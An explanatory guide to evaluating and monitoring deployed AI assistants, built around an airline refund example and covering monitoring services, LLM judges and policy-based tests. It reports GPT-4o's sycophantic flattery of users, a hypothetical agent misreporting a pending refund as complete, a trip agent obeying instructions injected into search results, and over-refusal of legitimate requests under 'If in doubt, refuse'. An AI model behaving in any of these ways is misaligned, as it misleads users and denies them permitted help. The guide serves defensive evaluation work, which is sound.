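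A model can still help find what the rules omit. The LLM judge in the τ²-bench test flagged 88 conversations in which the guard had allowed every call and explained its refusals. The researchers found that some of these flags were wrong, including 18 for activating mobile roaming when the company's records showed that the customers' lines were abroad. In other cases, the agent had broken a requirement that nobody had written into the rules, such as not transferring customers to staff too early. A smaller group of conversations revealed errors in the records of customers' consent, which a language model had produced from the conversation. The airline could use a judge to review completed refunds and suggest missing rules, while leaving the decision on each payment to the exact rule.

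### When plain English becomes code

A mistake in an exact rule affects every request that the rule covers, and plain English leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Several of the pitfalls that AWS describes could occur in the airline's policy:

| Wording | Possible misreading | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Up to $200" | Less than 200 | The gateway denies refunds of exactly $200 |
| "$200", when the payment tool counts in cents | 200 cents | The gateway denies every refund above $2 |
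| "No more than three refunds an hour" | Three per customer instead of three per booking | A family with four cancelled bookings has to wait |
| "If we cancelled the flight or the customer is a member and the amount is at most $200" | The limit applies in both cases | The gateway denies a full refund for a cancelled $600 flight |

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* includes a sample rule that uses a less-than sign to permit refunds below $200. This matches the policy AWS describes but not the airline's, so copying the sign is an easy mistake to make.

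Some policy wording can't be translated exactly into rules. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable". The newer translation service for Dogwood first splits a document into single requirements and sets aside those it cannot express. AWS explains that without this step, such a requirement could become a rule that passes validation but enforces the wrong thing.

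Validation can show that a rule is consistent, but not that it matches what the author intended. All four misreadings in the table would produce valid code. AWS therefore shows each translated rule beside the sentence it came from and leaves the final judgement to the policy's owner. The proofs in LeanGuard have the same limit. A language model drafted its rules and the researchers corrected them by hand, but the proofs would not reveal an error that both missed.

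Staff who know the refund policy can find many of these errors without reading code. They can write sample requests close to each limit and note the correct decision for each. For the airline, the samples would include refunds of $199, $200 and $201, a second refund on the same booking, and a $600 refund for a flight the airline cancelled. The developer can run these requests against a test copy of the payment system and compare the gateway's decisions with the staff's answers.

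## After launch: watching live behaviour and responding to it

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

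OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the checks found and why they missed the problem:

| Check before release | Result | What it did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Sycophancy, for which there was no test |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the release | Most harms that don't involve a malicious user |
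| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | Sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to look for |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |

The trial was also weak because OpenAI's trials measure success by the same kind of user rating, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, that the company had added as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in such a trial.

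OpenAI trusted the trial over the experts' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call". It watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

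The airline could face a similar problem if its provider updated the model and the assistant became too agreeable. The assistant might then tell an insistent customer that they could make a bereavement claim after travel. The airline would have changed nothing itself, and the customer would have no reason to complain until the claim failed.

### From a trace to a fix

Microsoft and AWS both sell services for finding such problems in live use. Microsoft made evaluation and monitoring generally available in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, on 16 March 2026 (skohlmeier, 2026, *Generally Available*). AWS released AgentCore Evaluations the same month (AWS, *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

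Both services work from traces, the step-by-step records of what an application did. A trace in Foundry includes the inputs and outputs, the contents of each tool call, the tool's response and the time each step took. These details can reveal errors that don't appear in the conversation. Microsoft describes a common one, in which a refund agent's request times out and the agent sends it again without checking whether the first one went through.

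Suppose the airline's assistant does this with a $90 refund. The customer receives $180 and a message saying that the $90 refund is on its way. Nothing in the message is suspicious, and the total is below the $200 limit, so the airline's rules allow both calls. The monitoring chain would work like this:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Record | The application saves a trace that contains both refund calls |
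| Sample | The monitoring service selects the conversation for scoring |
| Score | A short program counts the refund calls and marks the trace as a failure |
| Alert | Failures exceed the limit the airline has set, and the service notifies an engineer |
| Review | The engineer opens the trace and finds the timeout |
| Fix | The engineer suspends refunds, then changes the assistant so that it checks the first request before trying again |

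Microsoft adds that the payment system should itself reject duplicates.

A program can score this failure just by counting calls. For the bereavement rule, the airline would need an LLM judge, which makes some mistakes. AgentCore launched with 13 ready-made evaluators for qualities such as safety and task completion. Both platforms also let developers add their own, though Foundry's support for custom evaluators was still in preview in March.

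In Foundry, a falling score can trigger a message to the engineer on call. According to AWS, AgentCore plots each evaluator's scores over time, and a developer can set an alarm on the graph. Neither alert identifies the cause, so Foundry links each score to the trace that produced it. Before anyone changes the agent, Microsoft recommends checking whether a connected system has failed, customers have started asking for something new, or someone has changed the evaluator.

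A fixed set of test questions can help distinguish between these explanations. Microsoft lets developers rerun such a set on a schedule while also scoring live traffic. If both sets of scores fall, the application or the evaluator has probably changed. If only the live scores fall, customers may be asking questions that the test set doesn't cover.

The quickest response is often temporary, like OpenAI's change to the system prompt. The airline could stop all refunds with a "forbid" rule while it looks for the fault. For the permanent fix, Microsoft's procedure has an engineer review the change and includes a way to send only some conversations to the new version at first.

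A rollback doesn't help customers who have already received a wrong answer. If the airline has kept traces, it could search for everyone who received that answer and contact them.

Evaluators detect only the kinds of failure that people have defined, and OpenAI had not defined sycophancy as one before the GPT-4o update. Foundry therefore also has a tool that groups recurring behaviour in live traces, including patterns that no evaluator covers. Microsoft cautions that the tool's findings indicate likely problems and still need checking. People can also find unexpected failures. Before Gulf Air launched two agents for analysing its operations on 9 November 2026, several team members tried them in their own ways and found problems that the planned tests had missed. Teams can add confirmed failures to the tests for the next release.

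### How Foundry and AgentCore choose what to score

Having a language model score every conversation can be expensive. AWS's *SamplingConfig* gives cost and volume as the reasons for scoring only a sample. The two services select it differently:

| | Microsoft Foundry | AWS AgentCore |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic scored | The developer sets a sampling rate | 0.01% to 100%; the console's default is 10% |
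| Choosing particular traffic | By agent or conversation | Up to five filters on fields in the trace |
| What it scores | One turn or a whole conversation (both in preview) | A session, once it has been idle for 15 minutes by default |
| Where the results go | Azure Monitor | CloudWatch logs |

The AgentCore settings come from AWS's *Create online evaluation* and AWS's *create-online-evaluation-config*, and the choice between turns and conversations from Microsoft.

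A 10% random sample measures common failures well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the airline has 10,000 conversations a week and pays a duplicate refund in five of them. The sample has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of those five. Even if the evaluator caught every error in the sample, the error would have to happen 29 times for the chance of detecting it to reach 95%.

Filters can improve on this. The airline could create one AgentCore configuration that scores every conversation with a refund call, and another that scores 10% of the rest. If 500 conversations a week involve refunds, it would score 1,450 conversations instead of 1,000 and include every duplicate refund. But it would have to report the two failure rates separately, because simply pooling the results would give refund conversations far too much weight.

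Results also depend on whether an evaluator scores single turns or whole conversations. If a customer asks for $190 twice in one conversation, an evaluator that scores each turn separately will count two permitted refunds, while one that scores the whole conversation can add them up. If the customer returns for the second refund the next day, neither will detect the total, and the airline will need its payment records.

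AgentCore waits until a session is inactive before scoring it, so by default its scores arrive at least 15 minutes after the last message. That is soon enough to detect a bad update on the day of release but too late to stop a refund.

Developers can also score fewer conversations than they intended. In AWS's sample code, a sampling rate of 1.0 means 1%, but a programmer used to writing 100% as 1.0 could easily misread it. An older version of Foundry, described in the Korean documentation page *AI 에이전트를 지속적으로 평가(미리 보기)(클래식)*, let developers cap evaluations at up to 1,000 requests an hour. With a fixed cap, the share of conversations scored falls when traffic rises. An airline could therefore score its smallest share of conversations on a day when a storm cancels hundreds of flights.

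Some selected conversations may also go unscored. A moderator on the support forum Microsoft Q&A (2026) explains that Foundry labels an evaluation run "Partial" when some items fail, often because the service is under load. The airline should track how many conversations received a score as well as the average score. If long conversations fail more often than short ones, the average will mostly reflect the short ones.

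AWS locks any custom evaluator used by a running AgentCore evaluation, so developers have to make a copy to change its instructions. This prevents an unnoticed edit from making this month's scores incomparable with last month's.

### Why most alarms are false

As with the airline's LLM judge, a filter's precision falls when violations are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an application's million conversations contains a violation. The filter detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations.

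There are 1,000 violations, and the filter flags 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000 conversations, which is 9,990. Precision is therefore 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%. The general formula is:

precision = (detection rate × violation rate) ÷ (detection rate × violation rate + false-positive rate × (1 − violation rate))

The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same:

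| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Violations become ten times as common | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Catching every violation would barely help, because nearly all the alarms come from the 999,000 acceptable conversations. When violations are rare, a buyer should ask about the false-positive rate first and ask the vendor to measure it on ordinary traffic.

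Real filters can be much worse than the one in this example. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three openly available guardrail models on 13 public datasets. The models wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of acceptable texts on average and missed 46% to 59% of violations. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the lowest false-positive rate, 6%, but missed 49% of violations. At those rates, it would raise 510 true alarms and 59,940 false ones in a million conversations, a precision of under 1%. Most of the datasets consist of attacks or other difficult cases, so the model might wrongly flag far fewer ordinary customers.

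If each alarm in the original example took two minutes to review, 10,890 alarms would take 363 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work for one person. A second, more careful filter could shorten the queue. If it kept 80% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, staff would review 720 true alarms and about 500 false ones. But it would also discard 180 true alarms, raising the number of missed violations from 100 to 280.

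Automatic blocking would interrupt 11 acceptable conversations for every violation it stopped. That might be tolerable if the interruption briefly delayed a refund while staff checked it, but it would not be worthwhile if the application closed the conversation or suspended the customer's account.

False alarms also make trends hard to read. The filter in the example flags 1.09% of conversations, although only 0.1% contain a violation. If violations doubled, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, from 10,890 to 11,780. If the filter's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the number of flags would rise by 9%. An engineer watching only the total could not tell whether violations had doubled or the false-positive rate had risen slightly.

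Staff could read a random sample of the flagged conversations to tell whether violations had doubled or only the filter had changed. In a sample of 500, they would expect to find about 76 real violations in the first case and 38 in the second, compared with about 41 normally.

The 100 violations that the filter missed are much harder to find. They are spread among more than 989,000 unflagged conversations, and staff would have to read about 30,000 of these at random for a 95% chance of finding even one.

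### Checking a filter without reading the messages

Staff may not be allowed to read customers' conversations. Some companies promise their customers that nobody will, and large AI platforms offer settings that restrict human access or keep no data. The company can then see what its filter decided but can't check whether the decision was right.

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a partial solution in October 2026. They ran each guardrail on public datasets with known answers and recorded which decisions were correct. They then used these records to train or instruct a second model to predict, from a text and the guardrail's decision, whether the decision is right. They always tested the second model on a dataset they had not used to prepare it, to imitate the move to unfamiliar live traffic.

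The most accurate version used GPT-5.4 as the second model and gave it ten labelled examples. That model has to read the text, so this version suits companies that let software, but not people, read messages. For companies with stricter rules, the researchers tried giving a small model only a "fingerprint" of each text. To make one, software removes personal details, converts the text into 3,072 numbers, reduces each number to a single bit and adds random noise.

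| Guardrail | Share of its decisions that were correct | Accuracy of the predictions, best GPT-5.4 version | Accuracy of the predictions, fingerprints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 72% |

The first column of percentages shows how often someone would be right by assuming that every decision was correct, so it is the natural baseline. GPT-5.4 did clearly better than this baseline. The fingerprints added little, and for Qwen3Guard they did slightly worse than the baseline.

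These averages cover very different datasets. With Granite Guardian, two of the three GPT-5.4 versions improved on the baseline in 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, the only dataset made up entirely of harmless requests and so perhaps the closest to ordinary traffic. There may have been few mistakes to find in OpenOrca, but the result gives no reason to expect much help with false alarms in a customer service application.

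The method is better at ranking decisions than at estimating how many are correct. The researchers used smaller models for this part because GPT-5.4 did not supply the necessary probabilities. In the strongest result, the 20% of a model's decisions with the highest confidence scores were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the 20% with the lowest. But even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using the scores to estimate a filter's overall accuracy.

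A company could use the ranking to decide which cases to send to a stronger automated check. To keep errors among accepted decisions to 10% in these tests, it could accept only 24% to 36% of all decisions, depending on the guardrail, and would have to send the other 64% to 76% to the stronger check. The share needing the stronger check would probably be smaller on easier traffic, but the researchers had no live traffic to test this on.

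The airline can check some of its rules more simply. It can look up refunds in its payment records, and it can ask the live assistant about the bereavement rule from a test account to see whether the answer is correct.

### Checking that protections are switched on

Besides monitoring what its applications do, a company with many of them needs to know whether each one has the required protections. The Gap chatbot's abuse detection, for example, was badly configured.

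Foundry's compliance view shows administrators which applications break a requirement. Developers can also use it to check a single application against the requirements. Administrators set these through Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for enforcing rules on cloud resources. Microsoft lists requirements such as approved models, approved tools, permitted network destinations and filters for harmful content or prompt attacks.

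Each policy has an effect, which determines what happens when something breaks the policy. "Audit" reports the violation without blocking it. "Deny", where a policy supports it, stops anyone from creating or updating a resource in a way that breaks the policy. Suppose the airline requires a prompt-attack filter on every agent that talks to customers, and the baggage team tries to launch one without it. The agent would go live and appear on a list of violations under "Audit", but the platform would block its creation under "Deny".

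"Deny" does not switch off resources that already exist. If the baggage agent went live last month, it keeps running and stays on the list until someone corrects it, so the airline still needs a person to work through the list. Starting with "Audit" would show how many existing applications fail before the airline begins blocking new ones.

Microsoft also lets the airline correct many applications at once. This saves time when a setting is missing, but a stricter filter could start blocking legitimate customers in all of them on the same day. The airline should try the change on one application first.

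A clean compliance report is evidence only of how an application is configured. The support assistant could have an approved model and every required filter and still misstate the bereavement rule. An assistant without a prompt-attack filter can also behave well because nobody has attacked it. Microsoft similarly notes that a correctly configured agent can still attempt an action that breaks a business rule.

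The records help prove that controls exist. Foundry keeps versions of its policies and tracks where each one applies, so the airline could show an auditor when it began requiring the filter and which applications had it.

### Who must act on an alert

Someone also has to decide how to respond to an alert, which in the most serious cases may include whether to call the police. DW reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

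O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which its policy then required for a referral. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

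So the filter and the first review had worked. The dispute is about the threshold for contacting the police, which is separate from the classifier's threshold and needs its own written criteria. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had relaxed those criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the same account today, it would refer the account to the police. A team that changes a threshold like this should also review earlier cases that fell just short of the old one.

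The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 5 December, CP24 reported that a California judge had ordered the conversations to be made public in lawsuits by the province, victims and their families (2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Outsiders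 need the conversations to judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable at the time, though it may remain unclear whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

A lower threshold would also lead to more police reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI tries to limit this by reviewing flagged conversations before referring any to the police. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff read them in context and can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold so that companies do not each set their own.

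The airline's alerts will mostly be less serious, but it should still decide in advance who handles each kind:

| Alert | Who decides | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate refunds | The payments manager | Suspend the refund tool |
| Wrong answers about bereavement fares | The owner of the fare policy | Replace the answer with a fixed text and contact affected customers |
| A threat against a named gate agent | The security manager | Assess the threat and decide whether to call the police |
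| A required filter is off | The application's owner | Switch it on and review conversations from the period without it |

Each of these people needs a deputy and the authority to act without a meeting, because the airline's alerts may arrive outside office hours. OpenAI, for example, changed its system prompt late on a Sunday night.

### Legal duties to monitor

Monitoring after launch is also a legal requirement for some applications. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. This will often be the application's developer rather than the company that trained the model.

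High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An airline's support assistant would not normally count, but a similar one that ranked applicants for cabin crew jobs would. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. A company that uses another provider's high-risk system has to monitor it too, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

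Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

In the United States, NIST's 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI creates no legal duties. It divides the subject into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether it runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects on society. Foundry and AgentCore can supply data on several of these, but scoring one company's conversations will reveal little about large-scale effects on society.

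## 2026: written policies are turned into tests

General benchmarks, like harm filters, miss an application's own rules because they cover only what most applications have in common. An assistant that politely paid a customer $380 without approval might get full marks for helpfulness. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* likewise notes that a system can score well on generic measures while failing its own application's requirements.

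*SpecEval* (2025) had already tested models against their providers' own rules, checking whether a provider's written specification, its models' answers and its models' verdicts as judges were consistent with one another. No ready-made test exists for an individual airline's refund policy, and the airline would have to revise a handmade one whenever the policy changed.

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, free open-source software that generates tests from a policy written in plain language. It can test a single model or a whole agent, including agents built with other companies' tools. It saves the results as files on the developer's computer.

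### From a refund policy to test results

The developer first describes the behaviour to test, along with what the application does, who uses it and which tools it has. A language model expands this into a more explicit specification with definitions and edge cases. The method comes from *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a behaviour as a sentence with gaps and lists what can fill each gap. For the airline, one sentence might be "The assistant pays more than $200 because of [claimed approval]". The gap could be filled by an approval number from another booking, a forwarded email or the customer's word.

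These drafts need careful review. Agarwal and colleagues drafted specifications for two concepts, hateful rhetoric and digital empathy, and a different expert scored each concept's drafts from 1 to 5. Their more elaborate method, which reviews the literature and simulates a panel of experts, scored 1 for clarity on both concepts. A single prompt scored 1 on hateful rhetoric but 4 on digital empathy. The elaborate method did better on fine distinctions, scoring 3 and 4. Scores from two experts, both co-authors of the paper, aren't enough to settle which method is better, but the low clarity scores are a good reason for the airline's refund staff to read the draft before anyone generates tests from it.

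ASSERT next converts the specification into a list of allowed and disallowed behaviours, which the developer can edit. The airline's list might include these:

| Behaviour | Status | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Pay up to $200 per booking after the identity check | Allowed | A verified customer asks for a $120 refund that the fare rules permit |
| Pay more than $200 with a valid approval number | Allowed | A customer asks for $380, and staff have recorded an approval |
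| Pay more than $200 without approval | Disallowed | A customer asks for $190 twice on one booking |
| Accept a customer's word as approval | Disallowed | A customer says that a supervisor agreed to $380 |
| Pay before the identity check | Disallowed | A customer about to board asks to skip the check |

The allowed behaviours are there to reveal over-refusal.

The developer lists what should vary between tests, such as the type of customer or the tools available, and ASSERT spreads the cases across these dimensions. It can produce single messages or whole conversations, both ordinary and hostile. With five behaviours, six types of customer and four languages, the airline would have 120 combinations. A single test of each would give broad coverage but little information about any one combination. If the assistant failed 10% of the time in one of them, a single test there would miss the problem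 nine times out of ten.

ASSERT then runs the cases and records a full trace of each. ASSERT's *Concepts* warns that if the application is connected to live systems, the tests may change data or send messages. It recommends synthetic data, restricted credentials and isolated systems. Without these precautions, testing an airline's application could trigger real refunds.

Finally, an LLM judge compares each trace with the relevant rule. It gives a verdict, a reason, the behaviour or policy decision it relied on, and the turn or action that justifies the verdict. For the customer who asked for $190 twice, it should point to the second payment. An engineer can then check the verdict against one line of the trace instead of rereading the conversation.

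ASSERT's documentation warns that text in retrieved documents or tool outputs can influence the judge as well as the application. Results can also vary between runs.

### Why one combined score misleads

Microsoft demonstrates ASSERT on an agent that plans trips. The agent should respect the traveller's budget and not invent flight prices or obey malicious instructions hidden in search results. In five test scenarios, it refused requests it should have accepted in two (40%) and violated the policy in three (60%).

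Five scenarios are too few to estimate reliably how often the agent fails. Three violations in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The example is useful because it reveals that the agent was both too permissive and too strict, which a single score would not have shown.

The same problem could lead the airline to adopt a bad fix. Suppose its assistant wrongly grants 14% of the requests it should refuse, and wrongly refuses 2% of those it should grant. An engineer adds the instruction "If in doubt, refuse". Wrong payments fall to 2%, but wrong refusals rise to 12%. Whether the combined error rate rises or falls depends on the mix of requests:

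| Share of requests that the assistant should grant | Combined error rate before | Combined error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in a test made up mostly of attacks | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| 95%, as in ordinary traffic | 2.6% | 11.5% |

With the new instruction, the assistant does much better on the hostile test, but in ordinary use it would make more than four times as many mistakes, nearly all of them refusals of legitimate requests. The airline should therefore report the two rates separately and decide how many wrong refusals it will accept to prevent one wrong payment.

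### Microsoft's evidence for ASSERT

Microsoft examined whether ASSERT's extra steps produce better tests than generating cases more directly from the same description. The study covered five behaviours: social scoring, sycophancy, task adherence, tool use and unsafe health guidance. Microsoft ran the tests on three models and compared the results with an in-house baseline.

| Measure | ASSERT compared with the baseline |
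|---|---|
| Share of the intended behaviour covered | About 1.2 times |
| Cases in which the model did something worth inspecting | About 1.5 times |
| Separation between stronger and weaker systems | More than 4 times |
| Cases in which every model behaved the same way | About half |
| Distinct kinds of failure | Roughly twice |

Microsoft considers the last result only directional, because types of failure are hard to label consistently. The other ratios are hard to interpret because Microsoft's announcement did not include the underlying numbers. A ratio of 1.2 could mean that coverage rose from 50% to 60%, or from 80% to 96%. A case worth inspecting is also not necessarily a violation. The results favour ASSERT, but Microsoft chose the baseline and ran the comparison, and none of the five behaviours tested was a company's refund policy.

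Subject-matter experts also reviewed 15 generated sets of tests and found them generally well aligned with the intended policies. Microsoft gives no scores for this review.

A separate study compared LLM judges with people on more than ten behaviours. The judges scored every case, and people reviewed a sample for each risk. Judges and people typically agreed in 80–90% of cases, while people agreed with one another in about 90%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports similar figures from a different test, in which six people labelled 90 cases, with two people on each. They agreed with the LLM judge 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9% of the time.

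Agreement can be high even when a judge is useless, so these figures alone don't show that an LLM judge is almost as good as a second person. If people mark 10% of cases as violations, a judge that passes every case still agrees with them 90% of the time. Researchers therefore also use measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance, such as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people, so agreement there was well above chance. Microsoft did not publish a kappa for its study.

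### How consistent LLM judges are

A judge can give different verdicts when it evaluates the same material more than once. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) repeated judgments at a setting that allows random variation and found that the same judge gave the same verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with one another only 76% of the time. For the airline, changing the judge could therefore shift its violation rate more than rerunning the same judge would. Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces this random variation but does not remove a consistent bias, such as favoring whichever answer comes first.

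Consistency also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge answers to about 350 questions. Most concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the rest concerned violence and other obvious harms. The judges were more reliable on the obvious harms. Refund advice is closer to the regulated fields, so a judge's good record on violence is weak evidence of how well it would apply the airline's fare policy.

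Some disagreements were about what should count as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers in the regulated group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges were more lenient. A written policy can settle a disagreement like this by stating which advice the assistant may give.

Other disagreements are harder to remove. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the answers into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts changed. Command A, a model from Cohere, judged whether answers in the regulated group contained enough warnings, and its verdicts matched across languages only 70% of the time. Its verdicts on whether an answer was a refusal matched 99.9% of the time, but the agreement score corrected for chance was zero because almost none of the answers were refusals. The six judges were mostly small or older models, and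 current ones may be more consistent. The airline should still check its judge separately on each rule and in each language its customers use.

### Correcting a measured violation rate

Once the airline knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the violation rate that the judge reports. The judge flags some real violations and some acceptable cases, so:

flagged rate = detection rate × violation rate + false-positive rate × (1 − violation rate)

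Solving for the violation rate gives:

violation rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the judge flags 12% of cases, detects 85% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable cases, the estimated violation rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05), or 8.75%. In 1,000 cases, the judge would correctly flag about 74 violations, wrongly flag about 46 acceptable cases and miss about 13 violations. The estimate of 44% for Liu and colleagues' test of company policies comes from the same calculation.

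The formula dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The paper shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when violations are rare, because false flags then outnumber missed violations, and too low when violations are common. For the judge in this example, false flags and missed violations cancel out at a true violation rate of 25%.

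The airline has to estimate the judge's error rates from cases that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose the test has 1,000 cases, and staff measured the error rates on 100 violations and 100 acceptable cases. With Lee and colleagues' recommended method, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from about 2% to 14%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because more than 90% of the test cases are acceptable. If staff labelled 1,000 acceptable cases instead of 100, the interval would narrow to about 6% to 12%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using the results to decide how many more cases of each kind to label.

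The correction can also fail. If the judge flags 4% of cases and its estimated false-positive rate is 5%, the formula gives a negative violation rate. The true rate is probably low, but the test can't measure how low.

A more serious problem arises when a developer compares two versions of an application, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if violations become more or less common, provided that the error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when they change. Suppose the airline's old assistant breaks the policy in 10% of cases and the new one in 8%. The judge detects 85% of violations by either version, but it wrongly flags 10% of the new version's acceptable answers, compared with 5% of the old version's, perhaps because the new answers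 are longer.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 10% | 8% |
| Flagged rate | 13% | 16% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 10% | 13.75% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 10% | 8% |

The better version looks worse unless staff measure the judge's errors again. Fiedler found a similar reversal with real data. When Google's Gemma 4 31B judged two models' answers to biology questions, the difference between its detection rate and its false-positive rate was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

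The formula divides by the difference between these two rates, so a small difference magnifies errors in the estimate. With a difference of 0.80, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate shifts the airline's estimate by about one point, but with a difference of 0.18, it would shift an estimate near 9% by about five points. Fiedler advises developers to report the difference for each version before relying on a corrected comparison.

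Another method, which did better in Fiedler's simulations, estimates the violation rate from people's labels and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate. In its simplest form, staff label a random sample from the version under test. If they find violations in 9% of the sample, while the judge flags 13% of the sample and 12% of all cases, the estimate is 9% + (12% − 13%), or 8%. The full method also sets how much weight the adjustment gets. The airline would need to label a new sample for every version, which takes more staff time than reusing old error rates.

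### Safety Rubric Evaluators and the cycle of tests and fixes

On 18 November 2026 Microsoft announced a preview of Safety Rubric Evaluators, which bring ASSERT's approach into Foundry. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* presents them as a way to check that a control works before and after release. The service drafts a list of allowed and disallowed behaviours from a written policy, the agent's definition and its traces. The developer can edit this list and keep earlier versions.

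For each conversation, an LLM judge then reports separately whether the agent did something disallowed and whether it failed to do something allowed. Microsoft's older safety evaluators report an aggregate defect rate for undesired content. Microsoft's reason for the change is that the easiest way to eliminate unsafe answers is to refuse every ambiguous request.

Drafting the list partly from the agent's definition and traces saves work but can repeat existing mistakes. If the airline's system prompt omits the bereavement rule, the draft may omit it too. If the assistant routinely accepted claims after travel in the traces, the draft could list this as allowed. The owner of the fare policy should compare the list with the policy itself.

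Microsoft recommends a cycle in which developers test an agent, add a control where it fails, and run the tests again. Suppose the tests show that the assistant often pays $380 when a customer claims a supervisor approved the payment. The airline could use the Agent Control Specification to hold any such payment that lacks a valid approval number. The second run should include customers who have approval, since a badly written control could block them too.

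Live traces can supply new tests for the next cycle. Microsoft's tool for this selects varied conversations, drops near-duplicates and removes private content by default. A trace records what the agent did but not what it should have done, so in Microsoft's guide for a refund agent, people add the correct outcome to each case before using it as a test. The developer also needs a simulated payment system that can recreate the conditions of the original failure.

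To turn the duplicate $90 refund into a test, the airline would make the simulated system time out after it receives the first request. The assistant passes if it checks the status of that request before doing anything else. A program can fail any run with two refund requests. It can also compare the assistant's message with the simulated payment records, to catch an assistant that tells the customer a refund is complete while it is still pending.

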